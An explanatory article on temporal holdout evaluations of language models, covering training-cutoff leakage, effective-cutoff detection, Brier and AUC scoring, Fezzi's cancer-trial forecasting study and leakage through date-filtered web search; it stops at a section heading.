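# Temporal holdout evaluations: testing AI discovery with results from after the training cutoff

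## What a temporal holdout is and how it is scored

A temporal holdout is a test set that contains only outcomes or findings that became known after a chosen date. Researchers use it to test whether an AI system can work out an answer it has not read, such as an election result, the outcome of a clinical trial, the central idea of a paper or a physical theory. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text.

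Language models are trained on so much of what has been published that it is hard to tell whether a model can make a discovery or only repeat one. In 1986, it was a new hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold sends the small blood vessels of the fingers into spasm. The hypothesis, the reasons for it and a clinical trial have since been published. A current model that says fish oil might help, and gives good reasons, may only be showing recall, which means answering from memory of the outcome that training has stored in its weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). To find answers the model cannot have learned in training, testers look to the period after its training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contains nothing or almost nothing.

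### The condition

Fix a cutoff date *t*. The model's weights, any documents it searches, the question and the clues that come with the question must all carry only information from before *t*. The answer must date from after *t*. If *t*(in) is the date of the newest information in any of those four inputs, and *t*(out) is the first date on which anyone could have known the answer, the test is sound when

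*t*(in) < *t* < *t*(out).

Leakage happens when information from after the cutoff reaches the model or shapes the question. It is easy to miss in the clues given with a question. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether large, late-stage (Phase 3) cancer trials would finish. For a trial that stopped early, the enrolment listed in the public registry is the number of patients who had joined by then, so a small number hints that the trial did not finish. This is easy to overlook because enrolment looks like a fact about the trial's design.

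The right-hand side of the condition fails when a tester mistakes the date of a document for the date of an outcome. Sorting trials by when their results appeared in the registry doesn't reliably find unseen outcomes, because results appear a median of 12 months after a trial completes. All 675 trials in Fezzi's main set had reached primary completion (the last measurement of the main outcome) before the training cutoff of one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, so even the newest results might describe outcomes that model had seen. Fezzi advises testers to use the date of the outcome itself.

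When the condition holds, a correct answer cannot be recall. It can still come from reasoning, from recombining older knowledge, or from luck.

### Three designs

In a prospective test, the tester records the model's answers before the outcome exists. This design gives the most certainty, because nothing can leak from an event that has not happened, but it also takes the longest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that such an evaluation can last months or years, and that newer models may have replaced the tested one by then.

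A backtest avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved and restricting the model to what people knew at an earlier date. A tester can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, but the model's answers may still draw on later information. The safest version uses outcomes from between the training cutoff and the day of the test. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), which describes a system for generating scientific hypotheses, does this with papers from October 2025, none of which were in the system's training data. The paper distinguishes this from prospective validation, which would require waiting for future publications.

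That window is short for a recent model, so the sample is small. The main set has 675 trials, but Fezzi found only 136 more whose registry status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only 43 became final from July 2026 on, after the June cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, and nine of those had stopped early.

Evaluators can't safely enlarge the sample by telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1990. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears on the question only through cause and effect. A vintage model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch only on text from before a historical date. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English published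 before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930 and sizes from 340 million parameters to Talkie's 13 billion.

A vintage model can be tested immediately on decades of later history, which is why the proposal to test whether a model could find general relativity uses one. However, vintage models are weaker. The amount of text written before 1930 is fixed, and Talkie's 13 billion parameters are few by current standards, so a failure may reflect the model's size more than the difficulty of the discovery. The training text also has to be extracted from scanned paper. Talkie's developers used conventional text-recognition software for this because newer software built on AI models can insert present-day facts into old pages.

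### Where the method came from

Testing discovery by date is older than language models and comes from literature-based discovery, a branch of information science in which researchers search published papers for connections nobody has written down. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago started the field in 1986 by proposing a link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the reasoning with three letters. One group of papers shows that a factor A changes a bodily condition B, and another shows that B affects a disease C. Anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C. But if the two groups never cite each other, and other papers do not cite them together, perhaps nobody has read both.

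*EpiphaNet* (2010) retraces the search, which began with papers on Raynaud's. A few of them reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells, which led to the literature on blood factors. Some papers there, whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil was A, the blood changes were B and Raynaud's was C. Swanson and Smalheiser say that such a chain draws attention to a link that may be worth investigating, but does not prove that A affects C.

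Researchers at Albany Medical College presented a controlled trial testing this argument in April 1988, two years after it appeared, as Swanson reported in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) gives the full account of the trial, in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not.

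Today this would be called a prospective test, and Swanson's hypothesis passed, at least for part of the patient group. It was also a single case, and not a randomly chosen one, because Swanson had Raynaud's, as Moreau (2023) notes in *Literature-based discovery*.

For years afterwards, developers of discovery software tested it by rediscovery, which means checking whether a program can produce a known finding without having been given it. They gave their programs papers from before 1986 and checked whether fish oil appeared among the candidate treatments for Raynaud's. *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems* (Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, 2008) lists the problems with this method. A program may return hundreds or thousands of candidates, and one good candidate doesn't show whether the others are good. Developers also know which answer they want and can tune the program until it appears,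 so the answer leaks in through the developer rather than through the papers. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) shows how much the result depends on tuning. When Wren ranked candidates by the number of intermediate links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th.

Time slicing replaced the single famous answer with a large set of answers. The tester picks a cutoff date, gives the system the papers from before it, and scores the system on links that first appear afterwards. Moreau traces the method to 2001 work by Hristovski and colleagues, who ran a program on multiple sclerosis papers from 1990 to 1995 and checked whether its suggestions appeared in papers from 1996 to 1999. In *LitLinker*, Yetisgen-Yildiz (2006) split all of MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, at 1 January 2004.

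The usual stand-in for a discovery is a pair of terms. *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* (2019) counts a pair as new if it occurs in the later papers and nowhere in the earlier ones. If *G* is the set of new pairs and *T* the set that the system proposed, two fractions give the score:

- precision = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*|, the share of proposals that came true
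- coverage = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of new pairs that the system proposed (information scientists call this recall, but it has nothing to do with memory)

*Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) describes a system that processed papers published up to the end of 2005. Papers from 2006 to 2015 contained 1,193,495 new pairs. With light filtering, the system proposed over a billion pairs, which included 44% of the new ones at a precision of 0.05%. A much stricter filter cut the list to 131 million pairs, raising precision to 0.16% but lowering coverage of the new pairs to 18%.

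Those precision figures somewhat understate the system's performance, since a proposal counted as wrong in 2015 may be confirmed in 2020. Moreau's more damaging objection is that most new pairs are not discoveries. Professional burnout now appears with the Ebola virus in the medical literature, and Alzheimer's disease appears with the elderly. Predicting such pairs shows that a system can tell which terms will appear together. The date split ensures that the pairs are new, but it doesn't test whether they were worth finding.

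Time slicing is still in use. *Hakken* (2026) repeats the split at 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 so that its results do not depend on one date. Sorting papers by date was enough to keep the answers out of the early programs, because they worked only from the papers their developers supplied. But sorting does not remove what a language model has already learned in training.

### The Brier score and AUC

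Many temporal holdouts ask for a probability, and two measures are most often used to score it. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

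The square has a useful property. Suppose an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster scores best by reporting their honest belief. The second term is the uncertainty in the event, which does not depend on *p*.

That second term is also why a Brier score means little by itself. In Fezzi's main set, 75.4% of trials ran to completion. A forecaster who knows only that rate and predicts 0.754 for every trial scores 0.754 × 0.246, or about 0.185. That score shows no skill here, though it would show some on questions that split evenly. Scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared directly, and some forecasting tournaments adjust for difficulty.

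AUC, short for "area under the curve", depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities. It is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a forecaster might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two trials that finished, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that stopped. Of the four possible pairs of a finished and a stopped trial, the forecaster orders three correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 0.75. The Brier score is 0.175. Halving every forecast leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but worsens the Brier score to 0.231.

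Real models can show the same split. On Fezzi's main set, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUC of 0.767, well above guessing, and a Brier score of 0.223, worse than the constant forecast. It had answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and a confident answer that turns out wrong costs the full 1. When Fezzi rescaled the forecasts to make them less extreme, the Brier score improved to 0.148. (The model may have read about many of these trials, so the figures illustrate the measures and not its foresight.)

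Both measures are imprecise when the sample is small. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUC of 0.824 on the 43 trials that became final after its cutoff. Only nine of those trials were stopped, so the 95% interval runs from 0.688 to 0.935, which is consistent with anything from modest to excellent forecasting.

### Four kinds of task

Tests that meet the date condition equally well can still require very different work from a model, depending on how much of the solution the question already contains.

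A test may ask for the probability of a stated event, as Fezzi's does. Such a test is simple to score, but the question writer has already decided what might happen and what is worth asking about.

A temporal holdout may ask the model to choose among stated results, such as which of two findings an experiment produced. The score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing between two options gets half right on average. Because the right answer is among the options, the model has to recognise it but does not have to think of it. The wrong options must be written carefully, because their writer usually knows the real result and may make them sound false.

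A free-text idea is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer, because a person or another model has to judge whether it matches the idea in a later paper. A good idea that the paper does not contain gets no credit, much as a true link that nobody has yet published counts against a system in time slicing. The task may also be narrower than coming up with an idea from scratch. *MOOSE-Star*, for example, searches a collection of possible inspirations that includes the ones behind the held-out paper, then composes a hypothesis from what it finds.

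Finally, a test may ask for finished research, such as a proof, an analysis or a working method, so the model has to carry out the idea. A tester can check the proof or measure the method's performance directly, even if no human has published an answer for comparison.

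## How to tell whether a model already knows the answer

A temporal holdout depends on knowing when a model's information ends. Testers usually take that date from the developer, but it may be wrong for the subject they are testing. If it is off by a few months, the model may be recalling a result that testers think it predicted.

### Why a stated cutoff is a weak guarantee

Some developers don't publish a training cutoff. DeepSeek gives none for V4.1 Flash, one of the four models in Fezzi's study of cancer trials. A published cutoff may not apply to every subject. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but says in the model card that the data for some domains may end in January 2025. Training data also includes less about the last months before any cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

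A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it actually shows knowledge. *Dated Data* (2024) measured it separately for resources such as Wikipedia and found that it often differs drastically from the stated cutoff, particularly in newer models. One cause is that a web crawl from a given month contains many older pages. Another is that deduplication software is imperfect.

Developers may also train a model on newer text after its first long run on general text, and then on examples of good answers. Either later stage can add newer facts, so a cutoff that describes only the first run can be too early.

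If a model's knowledge ends later than its developer states, some of the "unseen" outcomes may be in the training data. If it ends earlier, the test is still sound, but the tester loses some usable questions.

The release date is a safer limit. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, call it a hard upper bound for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a published file doesn't change. The release date is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's servers, since the developer can serve a different model under the same name. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, Google's service used Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. The AUC was 0.868, up from 0.815 in a run a few days earlier.

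Using the later date shrinks the sample. The version of GPT-5.5 that Fezzi tested has the date 23 April 2026 in its name, which is almost five months after its stated cutoff. Counting from that date would remove at least 50 of the 136 trials in Fezzi's post-cutoff set.

### Finding the effective cutoff

*Dated Data* uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Calculating perplexity requires the model's internal probabilities, so the method suits open models. Pęzik and colleagues use a method that only requires the model to answer questions.

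A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from a sample of about 80,000 news items dated 2021 to 2025. Of these questions, 1,713 were chosen by hand, about seven for each week, because their answers were hard to predict, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. The tested model may reply "I don't know", and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer.

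In date order, the scores should fall abruptly where the training data ends. An algorithm called PELT looks for such falls by cutting the timeline into segments so as to minimise

(sum of the misfit within each segment) + *β* × (number of change points).

The misfit is small when the scores in a segment stay close to their average. The penalty *β* stops the algorithm from giving every random bump its own segment. The method doesn't need the number of change points in advance, so it can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

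Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two breaks may correspond to different training phases. Their results for six models show that asking a model for its cutoff is much less informative than testing it on dated events.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Change points |
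|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | not stated | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case for a tester, because its second change point comes seven months after its stated cutoff. A change point that late can show that the stated cutoff is too early. A change point before the stated cutoff doesn't justify using an earlier date, because it marks where the model's knowledge becomes thin, which may be well before it ends. For example, gpt-oss-120b's average falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, but OpenAI says that its data runs to the middle of 2024. A tester who used the change point as the cutoff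 would treat ten months of possibly familiar events as new.

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, because developers train many models to decline questions about events after a declared date. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions in its first segment and 95.1% in its last. Pęzik and colleagues therefore track refusals alongside the scores.

### Testing for memory of a single item

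An effective cutoff is an average over many events. A model's training data can lack most of a month's news and still include the outcome used in the test, so some methods check whether the model has memorized particular items.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines models that forecast the economy from central-bank statements. A model trained on commentary from 2022 doesn't need to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation is about to rise. In the paper's date-only probe, the model must give the outcome from the date alone. A good answer then can't come from reading the statement, but it may not come from memory of that quarter either, because economic series move slowly and a model that knows only the general trend will often be right. Within a single year, the paper found too few mixed outcomes to distinguish memory of the quarter from knowledge of the trend.

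*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's forecasting skill depends on memory. The tester asks the model to recall only the direction of a past movement, which yields a recall probability *r*. The tester then fits a regression that includes the model's forecast *s* and the product *s* × *r*. If the forecast predicts outcomes better where *r* is high, some of its apparent skill comes from memory.

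Other methods use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a given document was in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that these methods do little better than chance on models trained at full scale. They also test whether a model has seen a particular document rather than whether it knows the outcome, which it can learn from a news story without seeing the test question.

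A more direct method is a recognition probe, in which evaluators ask the model to identify the test item, for instance by giving its registry number. Fezzi's study is the most complete example.

### Fezzi's cancer trials

In October 2026 Fezzi downloaded the Phase 3 cancer trials with posted results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. After cleaning, 2,366 remained. The 675 that started after 2015 became the test set, and 166 of those had stopped early. Fezzi used the other 1,691 to train a gradient-boosted tree, a conventional statistical model with no pretraining on text that might describe the trials.

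A trial can stop early for reasons other than the drug failing. Lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the full collection. Slow recruitment was more common.

Each language model answered seven versions of the prompt. Six called for a probability. The seventh was the recognition probe, and Fezzi also scored the outcomes that the models recalled in response to it as forecasts. The table gives the AUC for each version.

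| What the prompt contained | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole design, but no title or registry number | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.767 |
| The same without enrolment | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Structured fields, without eligibility rules | 0.921 | 0.859 | 0.843 | 0.770 |
| Eligibility rules only | 0.869 | 0.801 | 0.760 | 0.705 |
| Condition and treatments only | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.734 |
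| Registry number and title only | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.813 | 0.717 |
| Recognition probe (recalled outcome) | 0.818 | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.720 |

The sixth row suggests that the models were relying on memory. Its prompt gave only the trial's number and title and invited the model to use anything it remembered. Every model came within 0.016 of its score on the full design without enrolment, so the design added nothing measurable once a model had the trial's name.

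#### The enrolment leak

The registry keeps every earlier version of a record, so Fezzi could compare each trial's final enrolment with its original plan. Completed trials had enrolled a median of 1.02 times their planned number of patients, and stopped trials a median of 0.47 times. Ranking the trials by that ratio alone gave an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.716 for the tree using all its fields. Planned enrolment, which was known at the start, gave an AUC of 0.455, no better than guessing.

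Without enrolment, the tree's score dropped to 0.556. The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051, so most of their score had to come from something other than enrolment.

#### The recognition probe

In the probe, each model saw a trial's design without the title, registry number or enrolment, and had to say whether it recognised the trial. If it said yes, it also had to give the trial's name, registry number and outcome. Claude gave the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Nobody can work out that number from a trial's design, so a correct one is strong evidence that the model remembers the trial. A "yes" alone is very weak evidence, because every model claimed to recognise at least 89% of the trials.

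The models also recalled trial outcomes. When they gave a definite outcome, it matched the registry 72% to 87% of the time. They recalled failure too readily. Of the trials each model recalled as terminated, 30% of Claude's and 53% of DeepSeek's had actually finished.

Recognising a trial helped some models more than others. Without enrolment data, Claude's AUC was 0.919 on the trials it could name and 0.849 on the rest, while DeepSeek did equally well on both. A model may have learned a trial's outcome even if it cannot produce the registry number, so a tester cannot discard the named trials and assume the rest are clean. Claude still scored 0.819 on the 178 trials that no model could name.

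#### Why splitting by results date fails

A tester could check whether the models rely on memory by grouping the trials by the year their results appeared. If they do, they should score worse on the newest group. The tree can serve as a control because it has no memory of the results, so any decline in its score must have another cause.

On Fezzi's data, this check seems to show that the language models did not already know the answers. The tree's AUC fell from 0.789 in the oldest group (results posted by 2022) to 0.550 in the newest (2025 onwards), while Claude's score without enrolment fell only slightly, from 0.915 to 0.886. It looks as if newer trials are harder to predict and Claude predicts them by reasoning.

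But Claude could already name 66% of the 137 trials in the newest group. Only 4 of the 137 first showed a final status after Claude's cutoff, because results appear so long after a trial completes. If a model has memorized trials in every group, its scores will also be flat across groups.

The tree was also a bad control, because its decline came from the enrolment leak. Stopped trials that post results late tend to have run longer and recruited more people. Their median enrolment was 63 in the oldest group and 358 in the newest, where it exceeded the median for completed trials. The tree's best predictor, low enrolment, therefore no longer identified stopped trials.

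#### Trials that ended after the cutoff

Fezzi then used the 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff, whether or not they had posted results. Each prompt used the last version of the trial's record before the status changed and left out enrolment.

| Model | AUC on the 675 older trials | AUC on the 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
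| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 remained above chance, but the 95% intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek include 0.5. Claude scored 0.156 higher than the tree, but the interval for that difference just includes zero (−0.007 to 0.305).

The fall suggests that the model had memorized the older results, but the newer trials may also be harder to predict. They had either been running until late 2025 or had their records updated late, and 27 had reached primary completion before 2024. Some stopped for reasons that are hard to predict from a trial's design. Of the nine that stopped in or after July 2026, the stated reason was an interim analysis for one and sponsor decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply for the others.

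### The window test

Fezzi tried to separate memory from difficulty by comparing models with different cutoffs, including Claude and GPT-5.5, on the same trials.

1. Take the trials that became final between the two cutoffs, from 1 December 2025 to 30 June 2026. There are 93, of which 26 stopped. Claude could have seen these outcomes in training and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Subtract GPT-5.5's AUC on these trials from Claude's. The lead is 0.010.
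3. Do the same for the 43 trials that became final from 1 July 2026, which neither model could have seen. Nine of them stopped. The lead is 0.237.
4. Subtract the later lead from the earlier one: 0.010 − 0.237 = −0.227.

If Claude led because it remembered outcomes, its lead should be larger in the window and the final number should be positive. The final number is instead negative, with a 95% interval of −0.447 to −0.042. Both models face the same trials, so difficulty that affects them equally cancels out.

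Two other pairs had negative differences, but their intervals include zero. The difference was −0.228 (−0.468 to 0.013) for Claude against Gemini and −0.057 (−0.254 to 0.154) for Gemini against GPT-5.5.

These three results are not fully independent, because they all use the same 43 trials for comparison. With only nine stopped trials, moving one from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would change its AUC by 0.11. Fezzi says that the large leads on this set are probably partly noise. A trial inside the window may also have left no trace in Claude's training data, which covers the last months very thinly. Fezzi concludes that remembered outcomes do not drive the differences between the models, but all of the models could still remember many outcomes.

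Fezzi lists further limits. The main sample includes only trials that posted results. A registry status can change weeks or years after a trial stops, so people may have known some of the outcomes before the cutoff. The models ranked in the same order on a stricter set, which also required primary completion no earlier than six months before the cutoff. The study makes many comparisons without correcting for their number.

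A similar test on news questions gave the opposite result. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024. DeepSeek led only where it could have read the answers, and was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen (0.23 against 0.21).

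The difference in subject may explain the conflict. Newspapers cover elections and ceasefires heavily within days, while a change of status in a trial registry may go unreported. A model is therefore more likely to learn of an election result or a ceasefire than of a registry change in the last months of its training.

### What a drop after the cutoff proves

Many benchmarks use a simpler check than the window test, comparing one model's accuracy on questions resolved before and after its cutoff and treating a drop as a sign that it memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie show that accuracy can also drop on newer questions when the model cannot have memorised any of the answers. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, then split the questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half.

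Their explanation is that a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, and that this background becomes stale as time passes. Accuracy can therefore decline with distance from the cutoff even if the model remembers no outcomes.

This creates a problem that more data can't solve. Let *m* be the average Brier score that a tester observes on questions from before the cutoff, and *m*₀ the score the model would have had without remembered outcomes. The benefit of memory is

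*L* = *m*₀ − *m*,

but nobody observes *m*₀. Suppose a model scores 0.10 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. If its honest score would have been 0.20 throughout, memory was worth 0.10. If better background knowledge would have produced 0.10 anyway, memory was worth nothing. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without outside information, any value from 0 to 1 − *m* fits the scores.

The absence of a sudden drop is also inconclusive. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, plotted the scores of six models on problems released after successive years and found that the scores changed gradually, with no sudden fall. This makes it less likely that memorised problems from one period dominate the results, but it cannot establish that the problems were new to the models.

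Even vague memories can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory moves the forecast from the one the model would make without it towards the true outcome. If memory closes a fraction *w* of the distance, the error is multiplied by (1 − *w*) and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². For example, if the model would give 0.6 without memory to an event that happened, its score would be 0.16. A memory that closes half the distance raises the forecast to 0.8 and lowers the score to 0.04, giving three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would.

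A jump in score exactly at the cutoff is better evidence that a model remembers the answers than a general decline is, because background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should end there. To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens, but removed the outcomes of forecasting questions from the second copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the first copy's score jumped by 0.052 and the second's by 0.012.

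They then looked for jumps in commercial models. GPT-5.5's scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the events. When they compared against models from other developers, they found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models. The method has limited power, so it could have missed small amounts of memory.

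Like Fezzi, Zhang and Stadie compare models with different cutoffs. They say this requires that, without memory of the answers, both models' performance would change with time in the same way. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, another model appeared to have leakage, but a better-matched control did not confirm it. Fezzi's window test depends on the same assumption for Claude and GPT-5.5.

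#### How the wording of a question changes the drop

The way a tester writes the questions can create or remove the drop in accuracy after the cutoff, even with the same source material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. A language model turned theorems from some of them into 1,643 questions that each took more than five steps to solve. Across eight models and both subjects, accuracy averaged 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

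They also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. The three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after the cutoff. Three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points on similar questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

Rewording had the same effect elsewhere. LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, is known for a clear drop in models' scores after the training cutoff. When a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions, the drop was no longer clear. On multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's news archive, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's 1.0-point drop into a 2.8-point gain.

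The model-written questions were still contaminated, but their new wording made a memorised passage much less useful. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 sampled documents 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the time for model-written ones. The sample is small because the calculation takes a lot of compute.

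Accuracy can also drop because a model assumes that unfamiliar information is false. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to spot invented references and found that most wrongly flagged many real papers published after their cutoff. This can happen even if the models' scores on older papers did not involve cheating. When the prompt reminded the models of their cutoff, they wrongly flagged fewer real papers, mostly because they declined to judge.

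### Whether a model can ignore what it knows

Several studies have measured how well models follow instructions to ignore knowledge from after a chosen date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. Their answers changed as they should for about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president on a given date, and for 70% of words whose meaning had changed.

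Telling a model that its knowledge ends at an earlier date worked for only 19.2% of questions where the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, when the Games took place, it is drawing on its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Most forecasting questions are indirect in this way. Models trained to reason at length did better, though DeepSeek-R1 still failed on about 30%.

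Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. Under stricter scoring of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff.

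They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, prompting it to answer as if its cutoff were zero to nine years before the event. The right answer was therefore always no. With the best prompt, the model answered correctly 89.5% of the time on average, so about one answer in ten still revealed knowledge from after the pretended cutoff.

Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 when answering forecasting questions. They then compared Brier scores on questions that resolved before every model's cutoff with scores on questions that resolved after every cutoff. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed more of the gap on business questions (91%) than on geopolitics questions (33%), possibly because heavy news coverage led the models to memorize geopolitical outcomes more firmly.

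Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations did not refer to later events, yet the remaining gap was larger than in other models (0.097 versus 0.067).

Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which supports the claim that the models used leaked knowledge. But this comparison doesn't control for how far ahead the models had to forecast. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have to forecast 2025 from the start of 2023, a longer horizon than for the older questions, while the humans made their predictions within two weeks of each question opening. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the longer horizon rather than leaked knowledge.

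Economic data gives more direct evidence. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether economists can trust a model's forecasts for periods covered by its training data. Models recalled exact past values of economic and financial series. Neither instructions to respect a historical date nor masking, which hides identifying details in the input, stopped them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the memory a probe detects is only a lower bound on what the model has stored. Li and colleagues recommend that forecasting benchmarks use only questions that resolve after the cutoff of every model in the comparison.

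## How later information gets in through searches and question wording

If questions resolved after a model's training cutoff, their answers aren't in its weights, but the model may still read them during the test. Many backtests let the model search the web, as a human forecaster would, but only pages from before a chosen date. For example, a tester in 2026 might ask whether North Korea will launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and allow only pages from before November 2021. The search engine still draws on the web as it is in 2026, and the tester already knows what happened.

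### Date-filtered search

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters let later information through. They collected 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and Google returned about 100 pages supposedly from before the day the question opened. The same procedure on DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the question and its answer, and scored the later information from 0 (none, or nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer itself). A score of 3 meant a major clue, such as the outcome of one part of the question.

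On Google, 71% of the questions returned at least one page that scored 3 or more, and 41% returned at least one that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A question counted even if only one page in a hundred leaked, so a model that reads only a few pages would encounter fewer leaks. The scores matched human labels exactly on only 76% of 134 pages, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

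El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that scored 3 or 4. In this test, nearly all the benefit of searching came from leaks. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer.

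#### How old pages come to contain new facts

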